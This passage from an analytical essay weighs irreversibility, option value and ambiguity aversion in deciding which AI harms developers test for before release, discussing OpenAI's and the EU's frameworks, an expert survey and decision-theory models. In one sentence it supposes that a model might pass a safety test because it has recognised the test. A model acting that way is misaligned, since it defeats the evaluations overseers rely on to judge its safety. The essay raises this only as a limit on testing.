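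The case is subtler when nobody yet knows how bad a harm will be. Suppose a harm causes a loss of 5 in the first period and then, with equal chances, either 0 or 10 in the second. Its average total is 10. If nobody can stop it, 10 is the correct figure, because no later news could change what anyone does. But if the developer can withdraw the model once it learns which case it is in, it avoids the loss of 10, and the lifetime loss is only 5. An analyst who gives both versions the average score of 10 repeats Henry's error and overstates the severity of the reversible harm. Subtracting the loss that a timely response would prevent corrects that score.

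Anyone adding a factor for irreversibility should first check what the severity score already includes. Developers, regulators and researchers treat irreversibility quite differently in their schemes.

### OpenAI: "instantaneous or irremediable"

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI most closely tracks dangerous abilities whose risks meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a scenario in which the harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that either people feel the severe harm at once or it is bound to follow because no feasible measure could put it right. OpenAI notes that Meta's Frontier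 AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly informed these conditions.

The framework runs little risk of double counting, even though its test for severity already counts deaths, which are permanent. It uses a yes-or-no condition rather than a score, so a severe, permanent harm gets no more weight than a severe, sudden one.

A rule that covers only harms that are sudden or beyond remedy could leave out a harm with a large lifetime loss. Fraud with AI tools that cost $50 billion a year for ten years would total $500 billion, well into OpenAI's severe range, but it would be neither sudden nor beyond remedy. Leaving it out may still be sensible. If a company can notice the fraud in the first months and act against it, a test before release prevents only those months of damage.

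OpenAI's list includes harms that are either instantaneous or irremediable, so it covers more than irreversible harms. An attack that blacks out a region is instantaneous, though engineers can restore the power. A slow loss of control over AI research might be irremediable, though nobody would notice it on any particular day. Both meet the criterion, which excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. A developer that treated the list as a list of irreversible harms and tested for those first would give extra priority to some harms that people can undo.

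In both halves of the condition, little can be done once the harm has begun, because there is no time in one case and no remedy in the other. The condition is therefore a rough version of one term in the rule for testing days, the loss avoided by testing now instead of later. It is a better guide to what to test before release than irreversibility alone, although a yes-or-no condition does not measure how much a later response would save.

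OpenAI does not always explain which half applies. For self-improving AI, it points to a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and is "potentially irremediable". It removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but did not say which criterion they fail. A campaign that slowly shifted voters' opinions might fail because it is neither sudden nor irremediable, or because the harm would fall short of the severe level.

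Nuclear weapons show that other conditions can outweigh severity. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet it moved both to a list for further research because nobody can fully study the making of a nuclear weapon outside classified settings. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the changes, OpenAI says an ability is a priority to prepare for in advance if it meets the five conditions. The conditions don't rank the abilities that meet them. When OpenAI does choose between two tracked dangers, testing for biological before chemical weapons, it cites the greater potential severity of biological weapons.

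In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching its highest thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to designate Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity.

The company's new monitoring also affects what should count as instantaneous. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this works, they can stop an attack that needs a day to do its damage, but not one that needs five minutes. Lifetime loss falls as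 monitoring gets faster, so a severity score needs updating when the safeguards change. This monitoring does not help with a model whose weights are already public.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian rules. Under this framework, OpenAI decides whether to accept a remaining risk by considering the scale and probability of harm in light of its safeguards. It does not score irreversibility separately, so it cannot double count it but may undercount it. The framework's definition of a systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and a harm that accumulates over decades may not look like an incident. The framework does cover harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for a harm that builds up gradually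 and that a company can correct.

### The EU Code and the World Internet Conference

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code published by the European Commission for complying with the AI Act, treats speed and irreversibility as separate characteristics of systemic risk. An appendix to its safety and security chapter lists both as contributing characteristics, as distinct from essential ones. A risk has high velocity if it could develop faster than people can respond. A harm is difficult or impossible to reverse if it is permanent, or if it is lasting and would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right.

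A blackout might therefore have the first characteristic, a slow loss of control the second, and an engineered epidemic both. This gives a developer more information than OpenAI's "or". It also treats reversibility as a matter of cost, which suits cases like the regrown forest.

Companies that sign the Code use the list mainly to decide which risks are systemic. They must assess four risks in any case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, they then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Using permanence to classify a risk as systemic, and then counting it in the severity, is not double counting, because the classification adds no weight. A company would be double counting if it gave points for each characteristic and added them to a severity score that already covered the lasting damage.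 The Code has no formula that requires this, but its list includes no warning against it.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, gives a scheme closer to a ranking in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The scheme sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether the harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility.

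Counting both duration and reversibility risks double counting, since a permanent harm scores badly on both. Scorers could avoid this by defining duration as how long the harm would last if nobody acted, and reversibility as how much of that time a repair would remove. Together with reach, the two would then give the lifetime loss after repair. The report does not define them this way. Time to intervene, under urgency, may count permanence a third time, because a harm that nobody can repair leaves no useful time to act after it begins. The effect of this overlap is limited because the conference sets no numerical thresholds and compares risks by judgement, without multiplying scores.

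The conference advises developers to test for dangerous abilities before release if urgency is high and the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, and to use the results to decide on stronger safeguards, restrictions or delay. If the effects build up slowly and leave time to intervene, it advises long-term monitoring. The executive summary calls for tests before release wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, without mentioning urgency. The two versions therefore give different advice about a slow, permanent harm. The fuller version fits the rule for testing days better, because people have other chances to catch a harm that develops over years, provided they act before it becomes permanent.

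### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks. It is based on a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

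A rubric defines each level for ten kinds of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" more than a million. For financial loss, "severe" means $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Because these are totals, they partly reflect how long a harm lasts. For most other kinds, the rubric grades how widespread or extreme the harm is, so a national collapse of infrastructure has the same level whether it lasts a day or a year.

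Only the environmental damage column grades reversibility at several levels, from minor and reversible damage up to the irreversible loss of habitats. The other columns suggest duration only in a few words, such as "brief" for a small disruption and "lock-in" for a permanent authoritarian takeover. An extra factor for irreversibility would therefore count it twice for environmental damage and for deaths, which are permanent and already counted in full. The factor could be justified for infrastructure, where the column does not distinguish long outages from short ones.

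The five-year limit cuts off part of any lasting loss. Suppose an AI failure costs the world $20 billion a year for twenty years, starting in September 2028. By the end of the study's period it has cost $40 billion, which falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic. A single loss of $100 billion in 2028 counts as catastrophic, although the lasting failure costs $400 billion over the twenty years, without discounting. Anyone who uses these scores to plan tests should add an estimate of the damage after 2030.

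The experts may have taken irreversibility into account without being asked to. One of them called the concentration of power perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk, because it produces "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". If this raised the expert's scores, adding a premium for irreversibility later would count it twice. The published averages don't show how many experts reasoned this way.

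Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. This is a dispute about how bad a permanent loss is, so it should be settled in the rubric, where raising the level for lock-in would address it directly. A premium on everything irreversible would also raise the scores for the extinction of a single species and a modest but permanent data leak.

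A larger problem is that the study's average severity scores hide differences in the chance of a catastrophe. The experts gave dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information 3.44. But they put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. If a catastrophe would be equally bad in both cases, and far worse than anything below that level, the expected loss from dangerous capabilities is about 1.7 times that from false information.

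The averages hide this because they treat every step on the scale as equal, while each step in the financial column is roughly a hundredfold increase in loss. Giving permanent harms an extra point to correct for the neglect of the worst outcomes would count those harms as about a hundred times more severe, but the release example supports a factor of at most about two. Averaging the losses instead of the levels would restore the weight of the worst outcomes without any reference to irreversibility.

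## Fourth view: the motive is dislike of unknown probabilities

A developer may want to test for one of two harms first even when both have the same lifetime loss and the same estimated probability. Years of records might support one estimate, while the other is a guess that the developer dislikes relying on. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion. The harms with the least certain probabilities, such as an engineered epidemic, are often also permanent, so ambiguity aversion is easily mistaken for concern about irreversibility.

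### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a chosen colour. Most people preferred to draw from the 50-50 urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

No estimate of the mix can justify both choices. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red must think it holds fewer than 50 red balls, and therefore more than 50 black ones. The same person should then choose it when betting on black.

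A second urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so yellow should not affect the choice. These preferences violate the axioms of rational choice that Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Savage was among the people Ellsberg tested, and on reflection he kept to the choices that violated them. A minority preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought this preference no less reasonable.

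### Rules for unknown odds

Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced the single probability with a set C of probabilities that the decision maker considers possible. An option f is worth its lowest average over that set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here u is the utility of an outcome, and E_P is its average under the probabilities P. In the second urn, the chance of drawing a black ball lies between zero and two thirds. If utility is counted in dollars, a bet on red is worth $33 whatever the mix, and a bet on black is worth nothing in the worst case. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67 whatever the mix, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $33 in the worst case, when the urn has no yellow balls. The rule reproduces both common choices.

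Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule exactly when their preferences meet a short list of conditions. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who likes two options equally must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a player might be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour removes the ambiguity, because the chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn's mix of colours.

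Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule that combines the best estimate with the worst case. In the release example, suppose the probability of harm, p, could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, with 6% as the middle estimate. An irreversible release is worth 2 − 20p, which is 0.80 at 6% and −0.40 at 12%. A developer who gives the middle estimate more than a third of the weight should publish under Ellsberg's rule but not under the worst-case rule.

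Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all the possible probabilities into account:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The inner average is the value of the option if the true probability is π. The function φ transforms that value, and the outer average weights each result by μ, the probability the decision maker assigns to that π. If φ is a straight line, only the overall average matters and the decision maker is indifferent to ambiguity. If φ bends so that losses count for more than equal gains, the decision maker dislikes ambiguity.

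Suppose the chance of harm is either 0 or 12%, and the developer thinks both equally likely. The release is then worth either 2 or −0.40. Let φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of unknown odds. The developer values the release at 0.80 when a is very close to zero, 0.21 when a is 1, and −0.06 when a is 2. The developer refuses to release once a passes about 1.7. As a grows without limit, the value approaches −0.40, because the worst-case rule is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out.

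Their rule also separates how much people know from how much they dislike not knowing. The possible probabilities and their weights describe the first, and the shape of φ describes the second. The worst-case rule combines the two, so if a developer using it bases a decision on a 12% chance of harm, colleagues cannot tell whether the evidence points that high or the developer is cautious.

### How ambiguity aversion passes for option value

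Now suppose that no information will ever arrive. The range is still 0 to 12%, and a developer who follows the worst-case rule refuses the irreversible release. With nothing to learn, quasi-option value is zero, so a developer who cared only about keeping the choice open would publish for 0.80. The refusal looks like what Arrow, Fisher and Henry recommended, because the developer is holding back a permanent step that has a positive value on average, but their reason for holding back doesn't apply here.

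The developer also refuses a release that lasts one period and then ends. That release is worth 0.40 by the middle estimate and −0.20 in the worst case. Since the developer refuses both reversible and irreversible releases, irreversibility cannot be the reason.

The smooth rule can make the two motives harder to tell apart. If a is between about 1.7 and 3.4, the developer refuses the permanent release but accepts the one-period release, because the stakes are twice as large when the release lasts two periods. The same developer would refuse a one-period release to twice as many users, so the difference is not an irreversibility premium, although it looks like one.

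The next table gives the values with and without learning, for known odds and for the worst-case rule.

| | Researchers will find the answer | Nobody will learn more |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of harm is 6% | Publish: 0.80. Wait: 0.94 | Publish: 0.80. Wait: 0.40 |
| The chance is 0 to 12%, judged by the worst case | Publish: −0.40. Wait: 0.88 | Publish: −0.40. Wait: 0 |

### Two diagnostic questions

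Two tests help identify the motive for the extra caution. If the caution remains when nobody can learn anything more, quasi-option value cannot explain it, which points to ambiguity aversion. If the caution vanishes when the probability is fixed at the middle estimate, that confirms ambiguity aversion.

The first question moves the developer from the left column of the table to the right, where there is nothing to learn. A developer who knows the chance is 6% waits in the left column and publishes in the right one, while a worst-case developer holds back in both. The second question moves the developer from the lower row to the upper, where the chance is fixed at 6%. In the right column, that change is enough to make the worst-case developer publish.

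A developer can both dislike unknown probabilities and value keeping options open. When researchers are at work and the odds are unclear, the worst-case developer prefers waiting to publishing by 1.28. If the chance is fixed at 6%, the developer still prefers waiting, but only by 0.14.

The second question can mislead when asked alone, because unknown odds can create real option value. Suppose the chance of harm is either 0 or 12%, with equal probability, and a report next period will reveal which, but not whether this particular model is harmful. A developer who goes by expected value and waits would publish if the chance is 0, for a gain of 1, and withhold the model if it is 12%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.50 with the report and 0.40 without it, so quasi-option value is 0.10. If the developer already knew that the chance was 6%, the report would be useless and the 0.10 would disappear,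 even though this developer is indifferent to ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion raises the priority of testing for harms with unclear odds, whether or not those harms are permanent. Before a now-or-never release with a known 6% chance of harm, a perfect test is worth 1.08. If the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, a developer who plans for the worst case would refuse to release without the test and get nothing. With the test, the developer could release the model if it proved harmless, so the test is worth 1.76 in the worst case, 63% more than with known odds. For a release that lasts only one period, the test's value rises from 0.54 to 0.88, also 63%.

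### Weitzman's catastrophic tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman gave an argument for caution about climate change. Scientists have limited data on how far temperatures could rise, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. If people are also risk-averse enough, the expected loss from the extreme outcomes can be infinite.

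A milder version works in the release example with a risk-neutral developer. Suppose that 95% of harmful models do damage of 10 a period, and that each tenfold increase in damage is a twentieth as likely. The average damage is 19, although the typical damage is 10. With a 6% chance that the model is harmful, a one-period release is worth −0.14 and an irreversible release −0.28. The developer refuses both, even though it knows every probability and has nothing to learn. If each tenfold increase were a fifth as likely instead, each level would add twice as much to the average as the one before, and the average would be infinite unless damage had an upper limit.

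Weitzman's argument doesn't require ambiguity aversion, because every outcome counts in proportion to its average probability. The argument is about severity, and a correct estimate of the lifetime loss would already include the whole tail. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinite result holds only with very fat tails and strong risk aversion. The weaker conclusion, that a typical case can badly understate the average loss, doesn't depend on that result.

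### The case for caution about untried harms

Companies that run chatbots can count cases of fraud and compare the count with their predictions. Nobody has a record of epidemics that AI helped to cause, so a developer who estimates the chance of one at 6% cannot check the figure. Experts with the same evidence could reasonably say 1% or 12%. This is close to the situation Ellsberg had in mind, in which people have some information but not enough to trust any one estimate.

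The worst-case rule makes this uncertainty explicit. It also guarantees that the chosen option will do at least as well on average as its stated value, provided the true probability lies within the range. A regulator answerable to the public may find such a guarantee easier to defend than a guess. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit also has a worst-case guarantee, but it covers what a firm might privately know.

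Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, criticize ambiguity aversion but defend some of this caution. They think that people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply a habit that serves them well elsewhere. People are sensible to suspect a trick when a stranger offers them a bet on an urn that the stranger filled. In the experiment nobody is manipulating the odds, so the same suspicion is a mistake.

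On this reasoning, a developer should treat misuse differently from accidents. An attacker, unlike an accident, can look for weaknesses that the developer did not test for, so the probability of harm from misuse depends partly on the developer's choice of tests. Pessimism about misuse can therefore be a sound response to an opponent. But the developer could reach the same conclusion by predicting what attackers will do, without any special dislike of unknown odds.

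### Changes of mind and unwelcome tests

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection is that ambiguity-averse people can change their minds in ways that harm them. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow, a player who follows the worst-case rule bets on "black or yellow". Suppose the player then hears that the ball is not yellow and may switch between black and red. The chance of red is now at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so the player switches to red. This in effect turns the bet into "red or yellow", which the player had rejected at the start. If "black or yellow" cost a dollar more, the player ends up a dollar worse off than if they had chosen "red or yellow" at first, whatever the colour of the ball.

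A player who foresaw this would prefer not to hear whether the ball was yellow, and might pay to avoid hearing it. A developer can have the same reason to avoid a free safety test. Suppose the developer knows the chance of harm is 6% and must publish now or never. A new test is equally likely to give a pass or a fail, but nobody knows what either result means, because a model might pass because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. After either result, the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, although the average over the two results is still 6%.

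A worst-case developer assumes 12% and refuses to publish whether the test result is a pass or a fail. Without the test, the developer would have published for 0.80, and so would give up anything less than 0.80 to avoid running it. In the first view, information could never do harm because a planner could ignore it, but a worst-case developer can ignore the result only with a way to commit to the original plan.

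Al-Najjar and Weinstein use sunk costs to illustrate a different problem with commitment. Suppose a player bets on red or black and wins $100 if that color is drawn. For $30, the player can also win if yellow is drawn. The player plans to pay and then bet on black, since this is worth $37 in the worst case, against $33 for betting on red without paying. If it turns out before the bet that the ball is not yellow, a player who paid and keeps to the plan bets on black, while a player who did not pay bets on red. Both know the same things and face the same choice, but they choose differently because one of them has already spent money.

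Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity, including the rejection of free information. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the worst-case rule becomes consistent over time if people build the range of probabilities one step at a time. In the test example, the developer would have to treat 12% as possible even before running the test, and would refuse to release from the start. But the starting range then depends on which tests the developer plans to run. Planning a test that nobody can interpret would be enough to block a release with a known 6% chance of harm.

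The smooth rule has its own difficulty with untried harms. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives it a foundation in a special case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This assumption suits an urn that someone can draw from many times, but it suits an epidemic poorly, because an epidemic may happen once or never and the weights on the possible probabilities would rest largely on judgement.

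### Worst cases on either side

The worst-case rule also depends heavily on the ends of the range, where people usually know least. If the range were 3% to 9%, the middle estimate would still be 6%, but the irreversible release would be worth 0.20 in the worst case and the developer would publish. The decision therefore depends on whether someone chose to include 12% in the range.

People who favour release can describe worst cases too. Suppose the model would help hospitals defend their computers, and withholding it carries a chance of between 0 and 3% of losing 10 in each period. The worst case of withholding is then −0.60, worse than the −0.40 from publishing, so the rule favours release. A developer who lists only the dangers of publishing will hold back, but may release the model after also listing the dangers of withholding it.

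### When unknown odds meet a permanent step

Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) compares ambiguity, where the odds are unknown, with ordinary risk. In its model, a risk-neutral firm that follows the worst-case rule owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory that it cannot put to any other use.

Their two-period example closely resembles the widget factory in Dixit and Pindyck's book, where building now was worth 600 and waiting a year 773. Now suppose the chance that the price rises could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the worst case, building now is worth 400 and waiting is worth 618. Building now loses more value, so the advantage of waiting grows from 173 to 218. If ordinary risk increases instead, so that the price might move to 50 or 350 rather than 100 or 300, with equal and known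 chances, building now is still worth 600 and waiting becomes worth 1,023. Both risk and ambiguity encourage waiting, but risk makes the opportunity more valuable and ambiguity makes it less valuable.

The release example follows the pattern that Nishimura and Ozaki found. Replacing a known probability of 6% with a range of 0 to 12% lowers the value of waiting for the researchers from 0.94 to 0.88 and the value of publishing from 0.80 to −0.40. The developer is worse off but has a stronger reason to wait.

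In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, a 2004 working paper published in 2011, Miao and Wang found that ambiguity can also make people act sooner, depending on whether the ambiguity ends once they act. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project now worth 100, whose value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. A payoff one period later counts for a fifth as much. If the chance of a rise is one half, the investor should wait for two rises before buying. If it could be as low as one quarter, an investor who assumes the worst case buys after the first rise, because the gain from buying is known and the gain from waiting depends on a probability that might be low. The value of the opportunity at the start falls from 0.80 to 0.25.

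An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it could commit its computers for two periods to an older, well-understood model, for a guaranteed gain of 0.90. If the chance that the new model is harmful is 6%, waiting for the researchers is worth 0.94 and the developer should not commit. If the developer knows only that the chance is between 0 and 12%, and judges by the worst case, waiting is worth 0.88, so it makes the irreversible commitment at once.

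Acting does not always end the ambiguity. Miao and Wang show that a more ambiguity-averse investor may invest later if the project will produce uncertain profits for years. Similarly, a developer who publishes a model's weights usually still does not know how much damage will follow. Miao and Wang also find that ambiguity about future profits leads a firm to close sooner, while ambiguity about what it would get by closing leads it to stay open longer.

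There is some evidence that people behave this way. Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* studies when executives use their right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile, which preserves the value of waiting, but tended to use them earlier when ambiguity was greater.

Extreme ambiguity removes the reason to wait. If a developer thinks the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 100%, waiting for the researchers and running a perfect pre-release test are both worth nothing in the worst case, because either would be certain to find the model harmful. The test was worth 1.76 when the upper limit was 12%, and it would be worth 1 at a limit of 50%. So a developer who plans for the worst case can lose interest in testing as they become more pessimistic, which is the opposite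 of what advocates of testing for epidemics first would want.

*Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (Basili, 1998) extends Arrow, Fisher and Henry's quasi-option value to people who face unknown odds and whose beliefs about events do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The resulting premium for preservation comes from being able to learn about the consequences of irreversible actions, so it should disappear under the first diagnostic question.

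Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, apply a related idea to an offshore oil field. Developing the field would cost $1.6 billion, and its oil is worth about $1.52 billion, but the right to develop it later still has value because oil prices might rise. They calculate this value twice, once from oil dealers' selling price and once from their buying price, and take the higher figure. They report $38.9 million and $38.5 million, but their formula and inputs give about $90 million and $89 million. In either case, ambiguity adds only about 1% to the value.

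Basili and Fontini take the higher figure because their decision maker is an optimist about unknown odds. More ambiguity makes the opportunity more valuable to an optimist but less valuable to Nishimura and Ozaki's cautious firm. So the size and even the sign of an ambiguity premium depend on the decision maker's attitude, which evidence about the harm cannot settle.

### An "irreversible authority premium" for AI agents

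A theorem from May 2026 gives a premium of this kind a formal statement for AI agents. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action that affects the outside world. The charge depends on a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. A risk measure, ρ, turns an uncertain loss into a single number and may give bad outcomes extra weight. The premium for permitting an action is

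max over M of [ρ_M(loss from the action) − ρ_M(loss from the safe alternative)],

or zero if this is negative. M ranges over the models of the world that the insurer considers possible, so the formula uses a worst case over models.

Chen proves that the premium is above zero under three conditions, which must hold in at least one of those models:

- The action never loses less than the safe alternative, and in some event that could happen it loses more by at least a fixed amount.
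- Nothing the agent does afterwards can remove all of that extra loss.
- The risk measure is sensitive enough to register the extra loss.

The second condition, which concerns irreversibility, matters less than the theorem's name suggests. The formula holds the agent's later behaviour fixed, so the first and third conditions are enough for a positive premium. The second condition keeps the premium positive if the agent can change its later behaviour to limit the damage.

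Suppose an agent pays $10,000 invoices and has a 2% chance of paying the wrong account each time. The safe alternative is to draft the payment for a person to approve. If the risk measure is a plain average and the money cannot be recovered, the premium is $200. If the company can always recover 80% of a mistaken payment, the lasting loss averages $40. Neither figure depends on learning or on unknown odds, so Chen's premium is not quasi-option value and does not require ambiguity aversion. In this example, the premium is the average lifetime loss from the third view.

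Ambiguity can raise the premium. If the chance of a mistaken payment could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the formula uses 3% and gives $300 for an unrecoverable payment. The extra $100 disappears when the chance is fixed at 2%, so by the second diagnostic question it is due to unknown odds.

The theorem also implies that allowing one more irreversible action raises the total capital an insurer must hold only if that action's worst-case risk is greater than that of every action already allowed. If the agent may already make $50,000 payments with the same odds, permitting a $10,000 payment adds nothing to the total, although the smaller payment still has its own positive premium. Chen does not claim that charging these premiums makes an agent safer overall, since an agent that avoids an action with a high premium might do something worse elsewhere.

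## Where the views part: permanent costs of delay and the limits of the theorem

Every calculation so far has assumed that waiting is the reversible choice. A developer that holds a model back this month can release it next month, and loses only the benefits in between. In the 1990s, climate economists pointed out that delay, or the policy that causes it, can have permanent costs of its own. They also showed that people who expect better information should sometimes take a larger step now, even if it is irreversible. These two points account for much of the disagreement about testing for irreversible harms first.

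### Climate policy and its two irreversibilities

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for about 120 years, so the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry seems to favour cutting emissions early, before we know how much damage they will do. But a company that scraps its machines for more efficient ones cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) compares the two effects. Society may want to emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or to spend less today on pollution control because the equipment may prove a waste.

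Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the first effect a "sunk benefit" and the second a sunk cost. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis ignores both. Ignoring the sunk cost biases it towards a new policy, and ignoring the sunk benefit biases it against one. Pindyck weighed the two effects for a government that can spend $2 billion to end the emission of a pollutant for good. Firms emit 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the stock now does $20 of damage a year, a figure that varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20% a year.

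At a discount rate of 4%, the government would adopt the policy under ordinary analysis once the damage reached $16 a ton, and at $20 the net gain is $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. With a standard deviation of 40%, it should wait until the damage reaches about $60.

Permanent pollution does not remove this bias towards waiting. If the stock never shrank, the ordinary limit would fall to about $11 and the correct one to about $21, still about twice as high. Adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. Pindyck warns that the result depends on how much of the cost is sunk, and that treating all of it as sunk may be extreme.

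Publishing a model's weights is more like Pindyck's policy than like pollution, because one step commits the developer to everything that follows. A law that nobody could repeal would also be like Pindyck's policy.

Sometimes inaction closes off choices. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) describe a lake that is filling with sewage. A town that builds a treatment plant can always stop running it, but if the town waits, other species may replace the trout, which may not return even after the water is clean. Fisher and Hanemann express the correction for learning as the value of later information after one choice minus its value after the other.

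In the release example, the researchers' report is worth 0.54 to a developer that has waited and nothing to one that has published, so the correction favours waiting by 0.54. If the developer could instead withdraw the model but never make up for a missed launch, the report would be worth 0.54 after publishing and nothing after waiting, so the correction would favour release.

### How large a permanent cost reverses the verdict

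Waiting for the researchers is worth 0.94 and publishing at once is worth 0.80, so publishing is better if waiting has a permanent cost above 0.14. This cost must be in addition to the benefits the developer misses in the first period, which the 0.94 already accounts for.

The margin is thin because a 6% chance of harm is close to the 5.3% at which the decision would change even without a permanent cost of delay. At 8%, the permanent cost would have to exceed 0.52 to change the decision, and at 10%, 0.90. If a harmful model did damage of 1,000 a period instead of 10, the cost would have to exceed about 119 at a 6% chance, almost sixty times what a harmless model would earn over its whole life. Permanent costs of delay can easily decide a close case but rarely outweigh a substantial chance of a very large harm.

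Some benefits are permanently lost if publication is delayed. Suppose a fifth of the model's benefit comes from curing patients, who stay well in the following period. Publishing in the first period then adds 0.20, for a total value of 1.00, so the developer should publish. A developer that counts the lifetime loss from a harm should also count the lifetime gain from a benefit.

A developer that waits can also lose its lead. If a rival could permanently take all its users in the meantime, waiting is better for the developer only if the chance of this is below about 15%, because the gain from waiting (0.14) is about 15% of the expected value of waiting (0.94). Society loses much less if the rival's model is as useful and as safe, because the users still get the benefits.

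A permanent cost of delay makes a quick test more valuable, because the test lets the developer release a harmless model without waiting. A perfect test is worth 0.94 when waiting has no permanent cost. If waiting costs 0.20, a developer with no test would release the model, and a perfect test is worth 1.08. So someone who worries about falling behind has reason to want faster tests, even if they oppose a long pause.

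### Should legislators wait?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies option value to regulators, who can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. Rinehart argues that the value of a new regulation should account for the flexibility they give up by adopting it. The public would still have some protection while regulators wait, because the American government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

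In the release example, a permanent ban on publication is worth 0, compared with 0.80 for allowing the release and 0.94 for a ban that expires after the first period. If the expiring ban had more than about a 15% chance of becoming permanent, no ban would be better. Rinehart's argument is therefore strong against rules that are hard to remove but weak against rules with a reliable end date.

The argument for holding back a law also leaves out irreversible harms that could occur during the delay. Rinehart thinks that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but an engineered epidemic may not be detected until it has begun. Holding back a law keeps the legislature's options open only if society can repair the harms that occur in the meantime.

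Bullock (2026) proposes a way to prepare while waiting, which Bullock and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently later. They would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on their models, hire people who understand AI, and help build up outside testing. Bullock points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

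In the release example, reporting rules and skilled staff make the researchers more likely to have an answer by the second period. Without that answer, waiting is worth only 0.40. A power to order the withdrawal of a hosted model could be worth another 0.40, since a release that somebody can end is worth 1.34. That power would have no effect on published weights.

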